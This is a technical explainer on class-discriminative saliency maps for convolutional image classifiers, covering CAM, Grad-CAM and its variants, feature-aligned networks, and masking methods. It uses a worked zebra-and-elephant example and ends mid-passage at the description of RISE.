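# Class-discriminative saliency maps for convolutional image classifiers

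## Convolutional classifiers and what makes a map class-specific

A saliency map for an image classifier is a grid of numbers laid over a picture, each scoring how much that place matters to the classifier's output. The map is class-discriminative if it changes with the class someone asks about and marks the evidence for that class rather than for the others. Researchers use these maps to check whether a network relies on an object or its background, to work out why a prediction went wrong, and to find objects in unannotated pictures. In an early example, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed maps for a network with 1,000 classes. The literature has grown a good deal since then. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers on just one branch of it.

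A recurring difficulty in that literature is that a map can look convincing but barely change with the chosen class. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, used five popular methods on four convolutional networks to compare the maps for the two highest-scoring classes of the same picture. Most of the methods did not separate the two classes.

In vision research, a "saliency map" can also mean a prediction of where people will look. Sirotkina (2026), in *Human versus Computer Vision*, tested six models that make such predictions. Each returns a single map per image, which is the same for every viewer and does not depend on a class. A classifier with 1,000 classes yields 1,000 maps per image, none of which predicts gaze. Human gaze also follows habits that have little to do with an image's content. On news images that people viewed at home through a webcam, a map that marked only the centre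 of the frame scored 0.715, where 0.5 is chance, while the best of the six models scored 0.692. The eye-tracking study *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* found a similar pull to the centre in the first 150 milliseconds of viewing, along with a preference for short eye movements.

### From pixels to class scores

A digital greyscale image is "a 2D grid of numbers" (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*), usually running from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image has three such grids. A convolutional layer slides a small block of learned weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid, called a feature map or channel, with high values wherever the local pattern resembles the filter. A layer with hundreds of filters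 produces hundreds of feature maps, which the next layer takes as input.

Two operations come between the convolutions. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Max pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. After several rounds of pooling, the maps are coarse. In VGG16, a sixteen-layer network that many of the classic experiments use, the last convolutional layer has a grid of only 14 by 14 cells. But each cell covers a large patch of the picture, and the filters at this depth respond to objects and body parts, while the early ones respond to edges and colours.

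The network still has to turn these grids into one score per class. Many older networks do so with several dense layers, which mix all the cells together. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, replaced those layers with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean, followed by one linear layer. If $A^k_i$ is the response of channel $k$ in cell $i$, and the grid has $Z$ cells, the score of class $c$ is

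$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k F_k, \qquad F_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i A^k_i,$$

where $w^c_k$ is the weight that the linear layer gives to channel $k$ for class $c$. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum instead of a mean, which changes only a constant factor.) The raw score $S_c$ is the logit of the class. The softmax then converts all the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{S_{c'}}}.$$

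Only the differences between logits survive this step. Adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability exactly where it was.

Many saliency methods also need the gradient, which is the rate at which a chosen output changes with each value in the image or a feature map. A backward pass computes all these rates at once. It starts with a top-down signal, which assigns a value to each output unit, usually 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class, and works back through the layers. At a linear or convolutional layer, it multiplies by the weights. At a ReLU, it lets a value through only where the unit was active, and at a max pooling layer, it sends the value to the position that had the largest response. Where the ReLU and max pooling layers let values through depends on the image, not the class. Simonyan and colleagues made their saliency map by taking the absolute value of the image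 gradient in each colour channel and keeping the largest of the three at each pixel.

### Three questions that people put to a map

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) call a visual explanation class-discriminative if it localises the target category in the image. In their example, a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation (a modified gradient method) produced very similar pixel-level maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer". Grad-CAM, which weights feature maps by their gradients, marked the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) distinguish class-discriminative maps from instance-specific ones. A map that traces the animals in a particular photograph is instance-specific, since another photograph would give another map, but it may still be identical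 for every class.

Locating an object of a given class is a slightly different task from marking the evidence for that class, and much of the confusion about saliency maps comes from this difference. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the field has no consensus on what the maps are for. Researchers use them to answer at least three questions: what in the image raises the class's logit, what favours that class over the others, and where the object is.

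In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, with "elephant" as the target class, a map that locates the object should mark the elephant, whether or not the network used it. If the network has learned that a large four-legged body is evidence for "elephant", the zebra's body also raises the elephant logit, and a map of the evidence for that logit can correctly include the zebra. A map of what favours "elephant" over "zebra" should leave out the zebra's body and mark the trunk and perhaps the ears.

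Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, found that the elephant map from their backward method did not suppress the zebra until they subtracted a map for "non-elephant". Gu and colleagues ran another backward method on VGG16 and got the same map, showing both animals, for "zebra" and "African elephant". Nobody can tell by looking at such a map whether it reflects evidence that the two classes share or is a by-product of the method.

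Williamson and colleagues describe the gap as one between support and specificity. A feature may have a positive gradient for both a class and its rivals. Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two pink birds. Their map for "Why spoonbill?" highlights the body, for its shape and colour. For "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", it highlights the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in a flamingo. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, they expect the dog's face to be the answer against both "golf ball" and "minibus". Most of the 999 possible contrasts did give much the same map, but the map against "boxer", a similar breed, highlighted the snout. A question about what favours a class is therefore incomplete without a contrast, which can be a single class or all the others together.

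The choice of output matters for the same reason. Simonyan and colleagues used logits because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. The probability is therefore a poor guide to what supports the class itself, though it is a reasonable starting point for comparing the class with others. The distinction disappears in a network with two classes and a single output logit, because whatever raises that logit counts for one class and against the other. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) proves this for one type of class activation map.

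An object can be in a different place from both kinds of evidence for its class. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on about 18,000 tags from the web, and its map for "father" in a family photograph fell mostly on the child. The map fails to locate the father, but it plausibly shows what the classifier relied on, because pictures tagged "father" tend to have children in them.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network to classify brain scans by tumour type. For pituitary tumours, their baseline was right 94.87% of the time, but the highest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the tumour in only 7.13% of cases. Earlier work had shown that cues outside the tumour, such as the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice, can predict its type in this dataset. The maps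 may therefore be poor, or they may be reasonably accurate maps of a network that relies on the wrong evidence, and Akter and colleagues do not claim to know which. Comparing a map with a doctor's outline of the tumour cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Doing so requires a test of faithfulness, the degree to which the map reflects what the output depends on. Such tests usually involve changing the image and measuring the effect on the score.

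### The zebra and elephant example

A network small enough to work through by hand shows these differences exactly. Its last convolutional layer has three cells, one over a zebra, one over an elephant and one over grass. The layer has three channels, which respond to stripes, to a trunk and to a large four-legged body. The network's classes are zebra, elephant and horse, though the picture contains no horse. Global average pooling and a linear layer without bias terms produce the logits.

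| Channel | Zebra cell | Elephant cell | Grass cell | Mean | Weight for zebra | Weight for elephant | Weight for horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Trunk | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Body | 18 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying each mean by its weight and adding up gives

- zebra: 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 1 × 7 = 10
- elephant: −1 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 7 = 7
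- horse: −1 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 1 × 7 = 4

The exponentials of 10, 7 and 4 are about 22,026, 1,097 and 55. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.950 for zebra, 0.047 for elephant and 0.002 for horse. Raising the trunk response by 1 in any one cell, including the grass cell, raises that channel's mean by 1/3 and the elephant logit by 2/3. Because the gradient is the same in every cell, at this layer it shows which channels matter to a class but not where in the picture they are active.

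The body channel will cause trouble because it adds 7 to every logit. For the elephant, the other two channels cancel, so the body channel's contribution equals the whole logit. The zebra's cell supplies 18/3 = 6 of that 7, and the elephant's cell supplies 1. The largest positive contribution to the elephant logit therefore comes from the zebra's body, followed by the trunk with 2.

Yet the body channel has no influence on which class wins. Without it, the logits would be 3, 0 and −3, and the probabilities would be the same. The elephant and zebra logits differ only because of the trunk, which favours the elephant by 3, and the stripes, which favour the zebra by 6, so the zebra leads by 3. A map of what raises the elephant logit should therefore mark the zebra's cell heavily, while a map of what favours the elephant over the zebra should mark only the elephant's. The second map matches the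 elephant's location, but only because this network happens to have a trunk detector.

### Families of methods

The most popular methods add up the feature maps of a late layer after giving each channel a weight for the target class. Eshghi and colleagues write their common form as

$$L^c = h\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big),$$

where $\alpha^c_k$ is the importance of channel $k$ for class $c$ and $h$ is usually a ReLU. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain the weights: from the linear layer, from gradients, or from trial runs of the network. The maps are as coarse as the layer they come from, but they can follow the class. For a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that "dome" marked the round upper part and "palace" the flat part below.

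Masking methods hide or keep parts of the picture, run the network again and record how the score changes. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a search for the smallest set of pixels that suffices for a given class. The network gave a photograph of a sundae a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce", and the search returned visibly different regions for the two classes. This network was a vision transformer, which does not rely on convolution. Masking usually takes many runs, and its results depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. Averaged over ten images, the target class kept a probability of 0.934 when a blur replaced them and 0.682 when flat grey did.

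A third family of methods sends a top-down signal from the output back towards the pixels. The gradient measures rates of change, while Excitation Backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation divide a quantity among the units below. These methods need only one pass and can show fine detail, but Gu and colleagues found almost identical maps for different classes in this family.

Contrast is more an addition to these methods than an alternative. It removes from the map any evidence that also supports the contrast class, and it can be applied at almost any stage. Prabhushankar and colleagues presented it in 2020 as a plug-in for existing methods such as Grad-CAM. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) replaces the target class's logit with the difference between that logit and a summary of the others before taking gradients. Williamson and colleagues remove the part of the target's gradient that it shares with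 classes the network often confuses with it. In the zebra and elephant picture, a contrast has to remove the body channel, which has a weight of 1 for all three classes.

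## Class activation maps from classifier weights and gradients

In a network that ends with global average pooling and one linear layer, every class logit already contains a map. Swapping the order of the two sums in the formula for the logit gives

$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i A^k_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i M^c_i, \qquad M^c_i = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_i.$$

The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map, or CAM, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2015. Its mean is the logit, so each cell's value divided by the number of cells is that cell's contribution to the logit. Zhou and colleagues set the bias of the linear layer to zero because it made almost no difference to accuracy. In a network that keeps a bias, the logit is the mean plus the bias, and the bias is not attributed to any cell.

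In the zebra and elephant example, adding up stripes, trunk and body with their weights for "elephant" gives the elephant map:

- zebra cell: −1 × 6 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 18 = 12
- elephant cell: −1 × 0 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 9
- grass cell: 0

The mean of (12, 9, 0) is 7, which is the elephant logit. The zebra map is (30, 0, 0), with a mean of 10, and the horse map is (12, 0, 0), with a mean of 4.

So the elephant map peaks on the zebra. The map correctly shows what contributes to the elephant logit, but it doesn't help locate the elephant. Zhou and colleagues located objects by keeping the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drawing a box around the largest connected region. For the elephant map, that threshold is 2.4, so if the two animals' cells touch, the box includes both animals.

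Removing the body channel would leave the probabilities unchanged but change the elephant map to (−6, 6, 0), which peaks on the elephant. Two classifiers can therefore output identical probabilities and still have different CAMs.

CAM's map is enlarged to the size of the image and laid over it. This assumes that each cell represents the pixels directly beneath it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls that "a huge leap of trust", though it adds that convolutional networks do preserve local information from layer to layer. The patch of the image that feeds into a cell in a late layer, its receptive field, is usually much larger than the square that the cell covers in the enlarged map, so CAM's values, which are exact for cells, are only approximate for pixels.

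CAM's other drawback is that it needs a particular kind of network. Zhou and colleagues adapted three well-known classifiers of the time, adding a convolutional layer before the pooling, and retrained them on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs. VGGnet's error rate rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, then fell to 44.9% with two more convolutional layers.

Average pooling probably also helps the maps cover more of an object. Every active cell raises a channel's mean, but only the strongest response affects its maximum, so detecting the rest of the object does not help a network with max pooling. A version of GoogLeNet with average pooling did slightly better than one with max pooling, with 56.4% of the boxes or their labels wrong compared with 57.8%.

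### Grad-CAM, step by step

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the need for a special network in 2016 by taking the channel weights from gradients. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and choose a class $c$.
2. Run a backward pass from the logit of that class and stop at the chosen convolutional layer. This gives the gradient of the logit, $g^{ck}_i = \partial S_c / \partial A^k_i$, for every channel and cell.
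3. Average the gradient over the cells of each channel to get one weight per channel, $\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i g^{ck}_i$.
4. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero: $L^c_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_i\big)$.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image and rescale it, usually to run from 0 to 1.

In a network with global average pooling, this gives the same picture as CAM. There the logit is $\sum_k w^c_k \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i A^k_i$, so its gradient is $w^c_k / Z$ in every cell. The average of a constant is the constant itself, which makes $\alpha^c_k = w^c_k / Z$ and

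$$L^c_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_i\Big) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(M^c_i).$$

Rescaling removes the factor $1/Z$, so the two methods then differ only in the ReLU. For the elephant, the channel weights are −1/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The map is (4, 3, 0), which is a third of the CAM and, like the CAM, peaks on the zebra.

When Selvaraju and colleagues left out the ReLU in one experiment, the share of wrong boxes or labels rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. They suggest this is because negative cells tend to belong to other classes in the picture. They also tried taking the absolute value of every gradient, which lowered the error slightly, to 58.19%, although the maps looked a little worse. In the example, absolute values would change the elephant map from (4, 3, 0) to (8, 3, 0), since the stripes would then count in favour of "elephant". This would rarely raise the error on the benchmark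 because, as Selvaraju and colleagues point out, most ImageNet pictures contain objects of only one class. A good localisation score on such pictures is therefore weak evidence that a map is class-discriminative.

Rescaling also removes information about how much evidence there is for a class, so a rescaled map shows only where that evidence lies. The zebra map and the horse map both become (1, 0, 0), although the zebra has a probability of 0.950 and the horse 0.002. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog imperceptibly, so that VGG16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the right animals. Their paper presents this as robustness to adversarial noise, which is accurate for locating the animals, but it also means that a clear, well-placed map can belong to a class with a probability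 close to zero.

### When dense layers follow

Grad-CAM can be applied to an unmodified VGG16, whereas CAM requires new layers and retraining. Selvaraju and colleagues found that, with one guess per picture, Grad-CAM on the original VGG16 got the box or label wrong for 56.51% of pictures, against 57.20% for CAM on the rebuilt network. With five guesses, CAM did slightly better, with an error of 45.14% against 46.41% for Grad-CAM. The main gain from keeping the original network was in classification, where the rebuilt network's error rate was about three percentage points higher.

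In a network with several dense layers separated by ReLUs, the logit is not a simple sum over the cells, so the gradient depends on the image and varies from cell to cell. Selvaraju and colleagues call the weight "a partial linearization" of the layers above, meaning that it describes how the logit would respond to a small change. The map therefore need not sum to the logit. Eshghi and colleagues list the usual problems with using gradients to measure importance: they can vanish or saturate, and they measure local sensitivity, which may differ from what a feature contributed. Score-CAM avoids gradients by rerunning the network on masked images, and Ablation-CAM does so by rerunning it with channels removed.

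Grad-CAM works for any output that has a gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about pictures, and asked it what colour a fire hydrant was. The map for "red" marked the red lower part, the map for "yellow" marked the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

They also used it to find a fault in a classifier that they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. The classifier was right on only 82% of test images, and the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added pictures of female doctors and male nurses and retrained the classifier, it reached 90% on a more balanced test set. This example is persuasive because retraining on the changed data supported the explanation that the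 maps had suggested.

### Guided Grad-CAM

A Grad-CAM map can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat, but it is too coarse to show whether the stripes or the ears matter. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by a map from guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is a backward pass to the pixels that discards negative values at every ReLU. The product for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes, and leaves out the dog in the same image.

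All the fine detail in this picture comes from guided backpropagation, whose maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are nearly the same. The class information comes from the coarse Grad-CAM map. Guided Grad-CAM can therefore highlight the right animal, but there is little reason to think that the lines within that animal are specific to the class, so their sharpness makes the result look more informative about the class than it is. In the zebra and elephant picture, the Guided Grad-CAM map for "elephant" would probably show a sharp outline of the zebra, because the coarse map for "elephant" is highest there.

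### What the variants change in the weights

Averaging the gradient over the cells does no harm after global average pooling, where it is the same in every cell. It can do harm in a network with a dense layer, which has a separate weight for each cell. To see how, take only the body channel of the example, with its responses of 18, 3 and 0. Suppose that a dense layer replaces the pooling and that its weights for "elephant" are 0 for the zebra's cell, 3 for the elephant's and 0 for the grass, perhaps because elephants usually stood in the middle of the training pictures. The logit is

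$$0 \times 18 + 3 \times 3 + 0 \times 0 = 9,$$

and all of it comes from the elephant's cell. Grad-CAM averages the three gradients to 1 and returns (18, 3, 0). The highest value is now on a cell that contributed nothing. If the weights were −1, 4 and 0, the average would still be 1 and the map would be the same, even though the zebra's cell would now lower the logit by 18.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed a remedy, which is to skip the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each response by the gradient in its own cell and then adds up the channels:

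$$L^c_i = \sum_k g^{ck}_i A^k_i.$$

For a network that ends in a single dense layer, the logit is $S_c = b_c + \sum_i \sum_k w^{ck}_i A^k_i$, where $b_c$ is the bias, so the gradient with respect to $A^k_i$ is the weight $w^{ck}_i$. The HiResCAM value in cell $i$ is therefore exactly that cell's contribution to the logit. In the small case, the map is (0, 9, 0).

Draelos and Carin measured how far Grad-CAM departs from these contributions on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects in 20 classes. They used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 with one dense layer and no global average pooling. In the ResNet, the average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. The distance for HiResCAM was 0 for every class because its map is identical to the contributions by definition, so the experiment does not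 test HiResCAM independently.

Grad-CAM nevertheless did slightly better at outlining objects. With the ResNet, its average overlap with the hand-drawn outlines was 31.8%, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging spreads the map beyond the places the network used, which happens to cover more of the object. Crowd workers judged the Grad-CAM map larger for most classes, including dogs (71% of answers, against 14% for HiResCAM), but judged the HiResCAM map larger for potted plants. *Cluster-CAM* (2023), by contrast, criticises Grad-CAM for marking regions much smaller than the object. A map can spread beyond the evidence the network used and still be smaller than the object, since that evidence is often a small part of it. The spread can mislead in medical images. For two lung findings in chest scans, Grad-CAM gave the impression that the network had used the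 heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

Three other variants also change only the weights. The table gives the factor by which each method multiplies the response $A^k_i$, omitting the class index. It also gives the elephant map in the original network with pooling, and the map for the body channel in the small case with a dense layer.

| Method | Factor for $A^k_i$ | Elephant map, with pooling | Body channel only, with dense layer |
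|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | $\frac{1}{Z}\sum_j g^k_j$ | (4, 3, 0) | (18, 3, 0) |
| XGrad-CAM | $\sum_j g^k_j A^k_j \,/\, \sum_j A^k_j$ | (4, 3, 0) | (7.7, 1.3, 0) |
| Grad-CAM++ | $\sum_j a^k_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_j)$ | (2, 1.8, 0) | (0.8, 0.1, 0) |
| HiResCAM | $g^k_i$ | (4, 3, 0) | (0, 9, 0) |
| LayerCAM | $\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_i)$ | (6, 3, 0) | (0, 9, 0) |

Fu, Hu and colleagues introduced XGrad-CAM in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020). They wanted the map's values to add up as closely as possible to the logit (conservation), and each channel's total to match as closely as possible the drop in the logit from removing that channel (sensitivity). XGrad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, with each cell counting in proportion to its response. As a result, the map adds up to the sum of all gradients times responses. In a ReLU network, this sum equals the logit apart from a bias term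 at any layer, and Fu and colleagues published code that checks the equation for any image and class. In the small case, the XGrad-CAM map adds up to 9, but most of the 9 is still on the zebra, because a single number per channel can change how much the channel counts but not where.

Grad-CAM++ aims to do better when a picture contains several objects of the class, some of which cover only a few cells. It drops negative gradients and, as *Cluster-CAM* explains, gives the remaining ones different importance with the help of higher derivatives. The coefficient is the second derivative of the output divided by twice the second derivative plus the third derivative times the channel's total response. If the output is $e^{S_c}$ and the network uses ReLUs, this simplifies to

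$$a^k_j = \frac{1}{2 + g^k_j \sum_i A^k_i}$$

wherever the gradient is positive. (The table leaves out a factor of $e^{S_c}$, which is the same for all channels.) In the network with pooling, the product in the denominator is the channel's whole contribution to the logit. It is 7 for the body and 2 for the trunk, so the coefficients are 1/9 and 1/4. The dominant channel loses influence, and the elephant's cell nearly catches up with the zebra's. The correction depends on the size of a contribution, though, and not on whether other classes share it.

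LayerCAM uses the gradient in each cell, as HiResCAM does, but keeps only the positive part. This removes the misplaced peak in the small case. It also removes evidence against the class, which makes the elephant and zebra maps less specific to their class. In the network with pooling, the stripes no longer count against "elephant", so the zebra's cell rises from 4 to 6 in the elephant map. The zebra map changes from (10, 0, 0) to (10, 1, 0) because the trunk no longer cancels the elephant's body.

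The choice among these methods often makes no difference. Ordinary ResNets, GoogLeNets and DenseNets end in global average pooling and one linear layer. At the last convolutional layer of these networks, CAM, Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map, apart from a constant factor and the treatment of negative values. For networks with one dense layer and no pooling, HiResCAM is the best justified. For networks with several dense layers, such as VGG16, Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for either HiResCAM or Grad-CAM.

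*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) proposes a method for the harder case. It starts from the dummy axiom in game theory, which requires that a part with no effect on the result gets no credit. Grad-CAM can violate this axiom whenever the gradient varies across cells, as it does for the zebra's cell in the small case. The method gradually changes the feature maps from a blank background to their actual values and accumulates each cell's gradient along the way. This satisfies the axiom even when the layers above are not linear, but it requires many gradient computations instead of one, and the result depends on the choice of background.

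In the network with pooling, the peak of the elephant map stays on the zebra for every variant in the table, because they all explain the elephant logit. Finer-CAM instead explains the difference between the target class's score and that of a similar class.

### Coarse cells and the choice of layer

For a standard 224 by 224 pixel input, the last convolutional layer usually has 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells. Each cell corresponds to a square 32 or 16 pixels wide, and enlarging this grid to the size of the image gives the finished map its smooth edges. Selvaraju and colleagues suspected that the coarse grid was why Grad-CAM missed the thin frames of bicycles in one experiment. Zhou and colleagues removed some late layers from GoogLeNet to get 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. The share of predictions with a wrong box or label fell from 60.1% to 56.4%, even though the shortened network classified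 the objects less accurately.

Earlier layers have finer grids, which may have 56 by 56 cells, each 4 pixels wide. But when Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to progressively earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG16, the maps for "tiger cat" got steadily worse. In a ResNet with 200 layers, the map changed little between neighbouring layers, except for large changes where the network reduced its resolution. In the early blocks, the map no longer highlighted the right animal.

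The averaging step explains part of this failure. A shallow filter may respond to any slanted edge, whether it belongs to a stripe or a trunk. The elephant logit may rise with the edges on the trunk and fall with those on the stripes. Averaging can cancel these two effects, which removes the filter from the map. If they do not cancel, the same weight applies to both animals. LayerCAM can treat the two places differently because it has a weight for each cell, and *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) describes it as designed for shallow layers. LayerCAM also combines maps from several depths because, according to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), deep layers locate an object only roughly, while shallow layers hold the details.

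In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) compared several methods at the end of the shallowest stage of four networks, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Their score combines how the class probability changes when they alter the most and the least important pixels, how compact the map is, and how stable it is when they apply the method again to the masked image. LayerCAM scored 0.52 in ResNet-18 and 0.28 in VGG11, compared with 0.37 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM++. The scores varied greatly between pictures, with standard deviations of about 0.3, but LayerCAM had a higher average than Grad-CAM++ in all four networks. Guided Grad-CAM scored 0.51 in ResNet-18, close to LayerCAM, and 0.42 in VGG11, well above it.

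They then tried to combine the detail of shallow layers with the class information of deep ones. Their method, RefineCAM, enlarges the maps from all the chosen layers to the size of the image and multiplies them, so a pixel stays bright only if it is bright in every map. This raised the score of Grad-CAM++ in ResNet-18 from 0.37 to 0.51, but that of LayerCAM only from 0.52 to 0.55, and Guided Grad-CAM got worse. Some of the gain may come from the score, which favors compact maps, since multiplying values between 0 and 1 can only shrink the marked area before rescaling. Domeniconi and colleagues note that the method cannot recover a region that one of the maps has missed. It also cannot correct a deep map that peaks on the wrong animal, so for "elephant" in the example, it would most likely still highlight the zebra, only more sharply.

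### Networks whose feature maps are already class maps

All these methods have to work out which channels matter for which class, but this can also be fixed before training. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, March 2026) describes FA-CNN, a convolutional network in which every channel of the last convolutional layer belongs to a single class. With $R$ channels per class, the first $R$ feature maps belong to the first class, the next $R$ to the second, and so on. The score of a class is the mean of its own feature maps over all their cells, so there are no weights to learn after the last convolutional layer.

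Under this arrangement, the gradient of a class score is the same positive constant in every cell of that class's own feature maps and zero in all the others. Grad-CAM's weighted sum is therefore proportional to the average of the class's $R$ maps. Its final ReLU changes nothing, because earlier ReLUs have already made the responses non-negative. A single forward pass yields the maps for all classes, with no backward pass.

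Farvardin and Chapman also wanted channels to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. An ordinary convolution can move a feature from any channel to any other. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, discourages this but does not prevent it, because the new values can be much larger than the old. FA-CNN limits them. If $X_L$ stands for the feature maps of layer $L$ and $F$ for the convolutional block, then

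$$X_L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\big(1 - \tfrac{1}{L}\big)X_{L-1} + \tfrac{1}{L}\tanh\big(F(X_{L-1})\big)\Big).$$

The tanh function keeps the new part between −1 and 1, and the new part's share falls with depth. Farvardin and Chapman prove that in a network of $N$ layers, after suitable rescaling, no value changes by more than $1/N$ from one layer to the next. One can therefore follow how a class map develops through the network. In a photograph of a stork, the "stork" maps in the early layers responded to the grass behind the bird. That response faded after layer 9, and from layer 12 onwards the maps closely matched Grad-CAM.

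The restrictions reduce accuracy only slightly. FA-CNN correctly classified 81.78% of pictures in a 100-class subset of ImageNet and 77.03% in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures. A ResNet-18 with standard training reached 83.44% and 77.31%, but it did worse than FA-CNN on both datasets when trained with FA-CNN's minimal procedure. Farvardin and Chapman also removed pixels that the maps ranked as unimportant and checked whether the network still recognised the picture. FA-CNN's maps performed about as well as those of two masking methods when 40% to 60% of the pixels were removed. The masking methods did better when only a few pixels were removed, possibly because they also detect evidence against a class.

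An FA-CNN's maps cannot show evidence against a class, because each channel either counts toward the class or has no effect on it. In the zebra and elephant network, stripes have a weight of −1 for "elephant". An FA-CNN cannot apply that negative weight in its last step, so earlier layers would have to lower the elephant maps wherever there are stripes.

However, it treats evidence shared between classes differently than a softmax classifier does. Farvardin and Chapman divide each class score by the sum of the scores to get the final outputs. Scores of 10 for "zebra" and 7 and 4 for two other classes would become 0.48, 0.33 and 0.19. Subtracting 4 from each score leaves 6, 3 and 0, which raises the output for "zebra" to 0.67, whereas softmax outputs would not change. Training should therefore push features common to all classes, such as a large four-legged body, out of the class maps. In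 one photograph of a shipping crate and a trash can, the maps for the two classes marked the two objects, but these objects have far less in common than a zebra and a horse.

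## Maps computed by masking the image or removing channels

A score can depend on a feature and still have a gradient of zero, because small changes in the feature no longer affect it. Suppose the score is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $x$ is the response of some feature. The score rises with $x$ until $x$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 3$ the gradient is zero, but removing the feature would lower the score from 1 to 0.

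In an example from *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) took three VGG16 channels with Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021 and, for each one, showed the network only the part of the image where that channel was active. The channel with the largest weight raised the class score the least.

Masking and ablation methods make a large change to the image or feature maps instead of relying on gradients. The zebra and elephant network is a useful control for these methods because its logits are linear in the feature maps, so their gradients don't saturate. If a method is more class-specific on this network, the improvement must come from something other than avoiding gradients.

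### Covering parts of the picture

The simplest of these methods is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They wanted to know whether a classifier finds the object or relies on its surroundings, so they moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the output at each position. If $x_{\setminus r}$ is the picture with region $r$ covered, the value of the map there is

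$$L^c_r = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus r}).$$

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, ran occlusion with a 64 × 64 pixel square moved in steps of 8 pixels. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, the square has 21 × 21 = 441 positions, each requiring a forward pass.

In the example, suppose that covering a cell sets all its responses to zero. Covering the zebra's cell lowers the elephant logit from 7 to 3, and covering the elephant's cell lowers it from 7 to 4. The map of these drops is (4, 3, 0), the same as Grad-CAM's.

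Occlusion can miss evidence that occurs twice. If there are two zebras, covering one of them may hardly lower the zebra score. RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, hides about half of the picture at a time. Petsiuk and colleagues fill a 7 by 7 grid with random zeros and ones, enlarge it with soft edges to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a 224 by 224 window at a random position and multiply the picture by it. After $N$ such masks $m_n$, the map is

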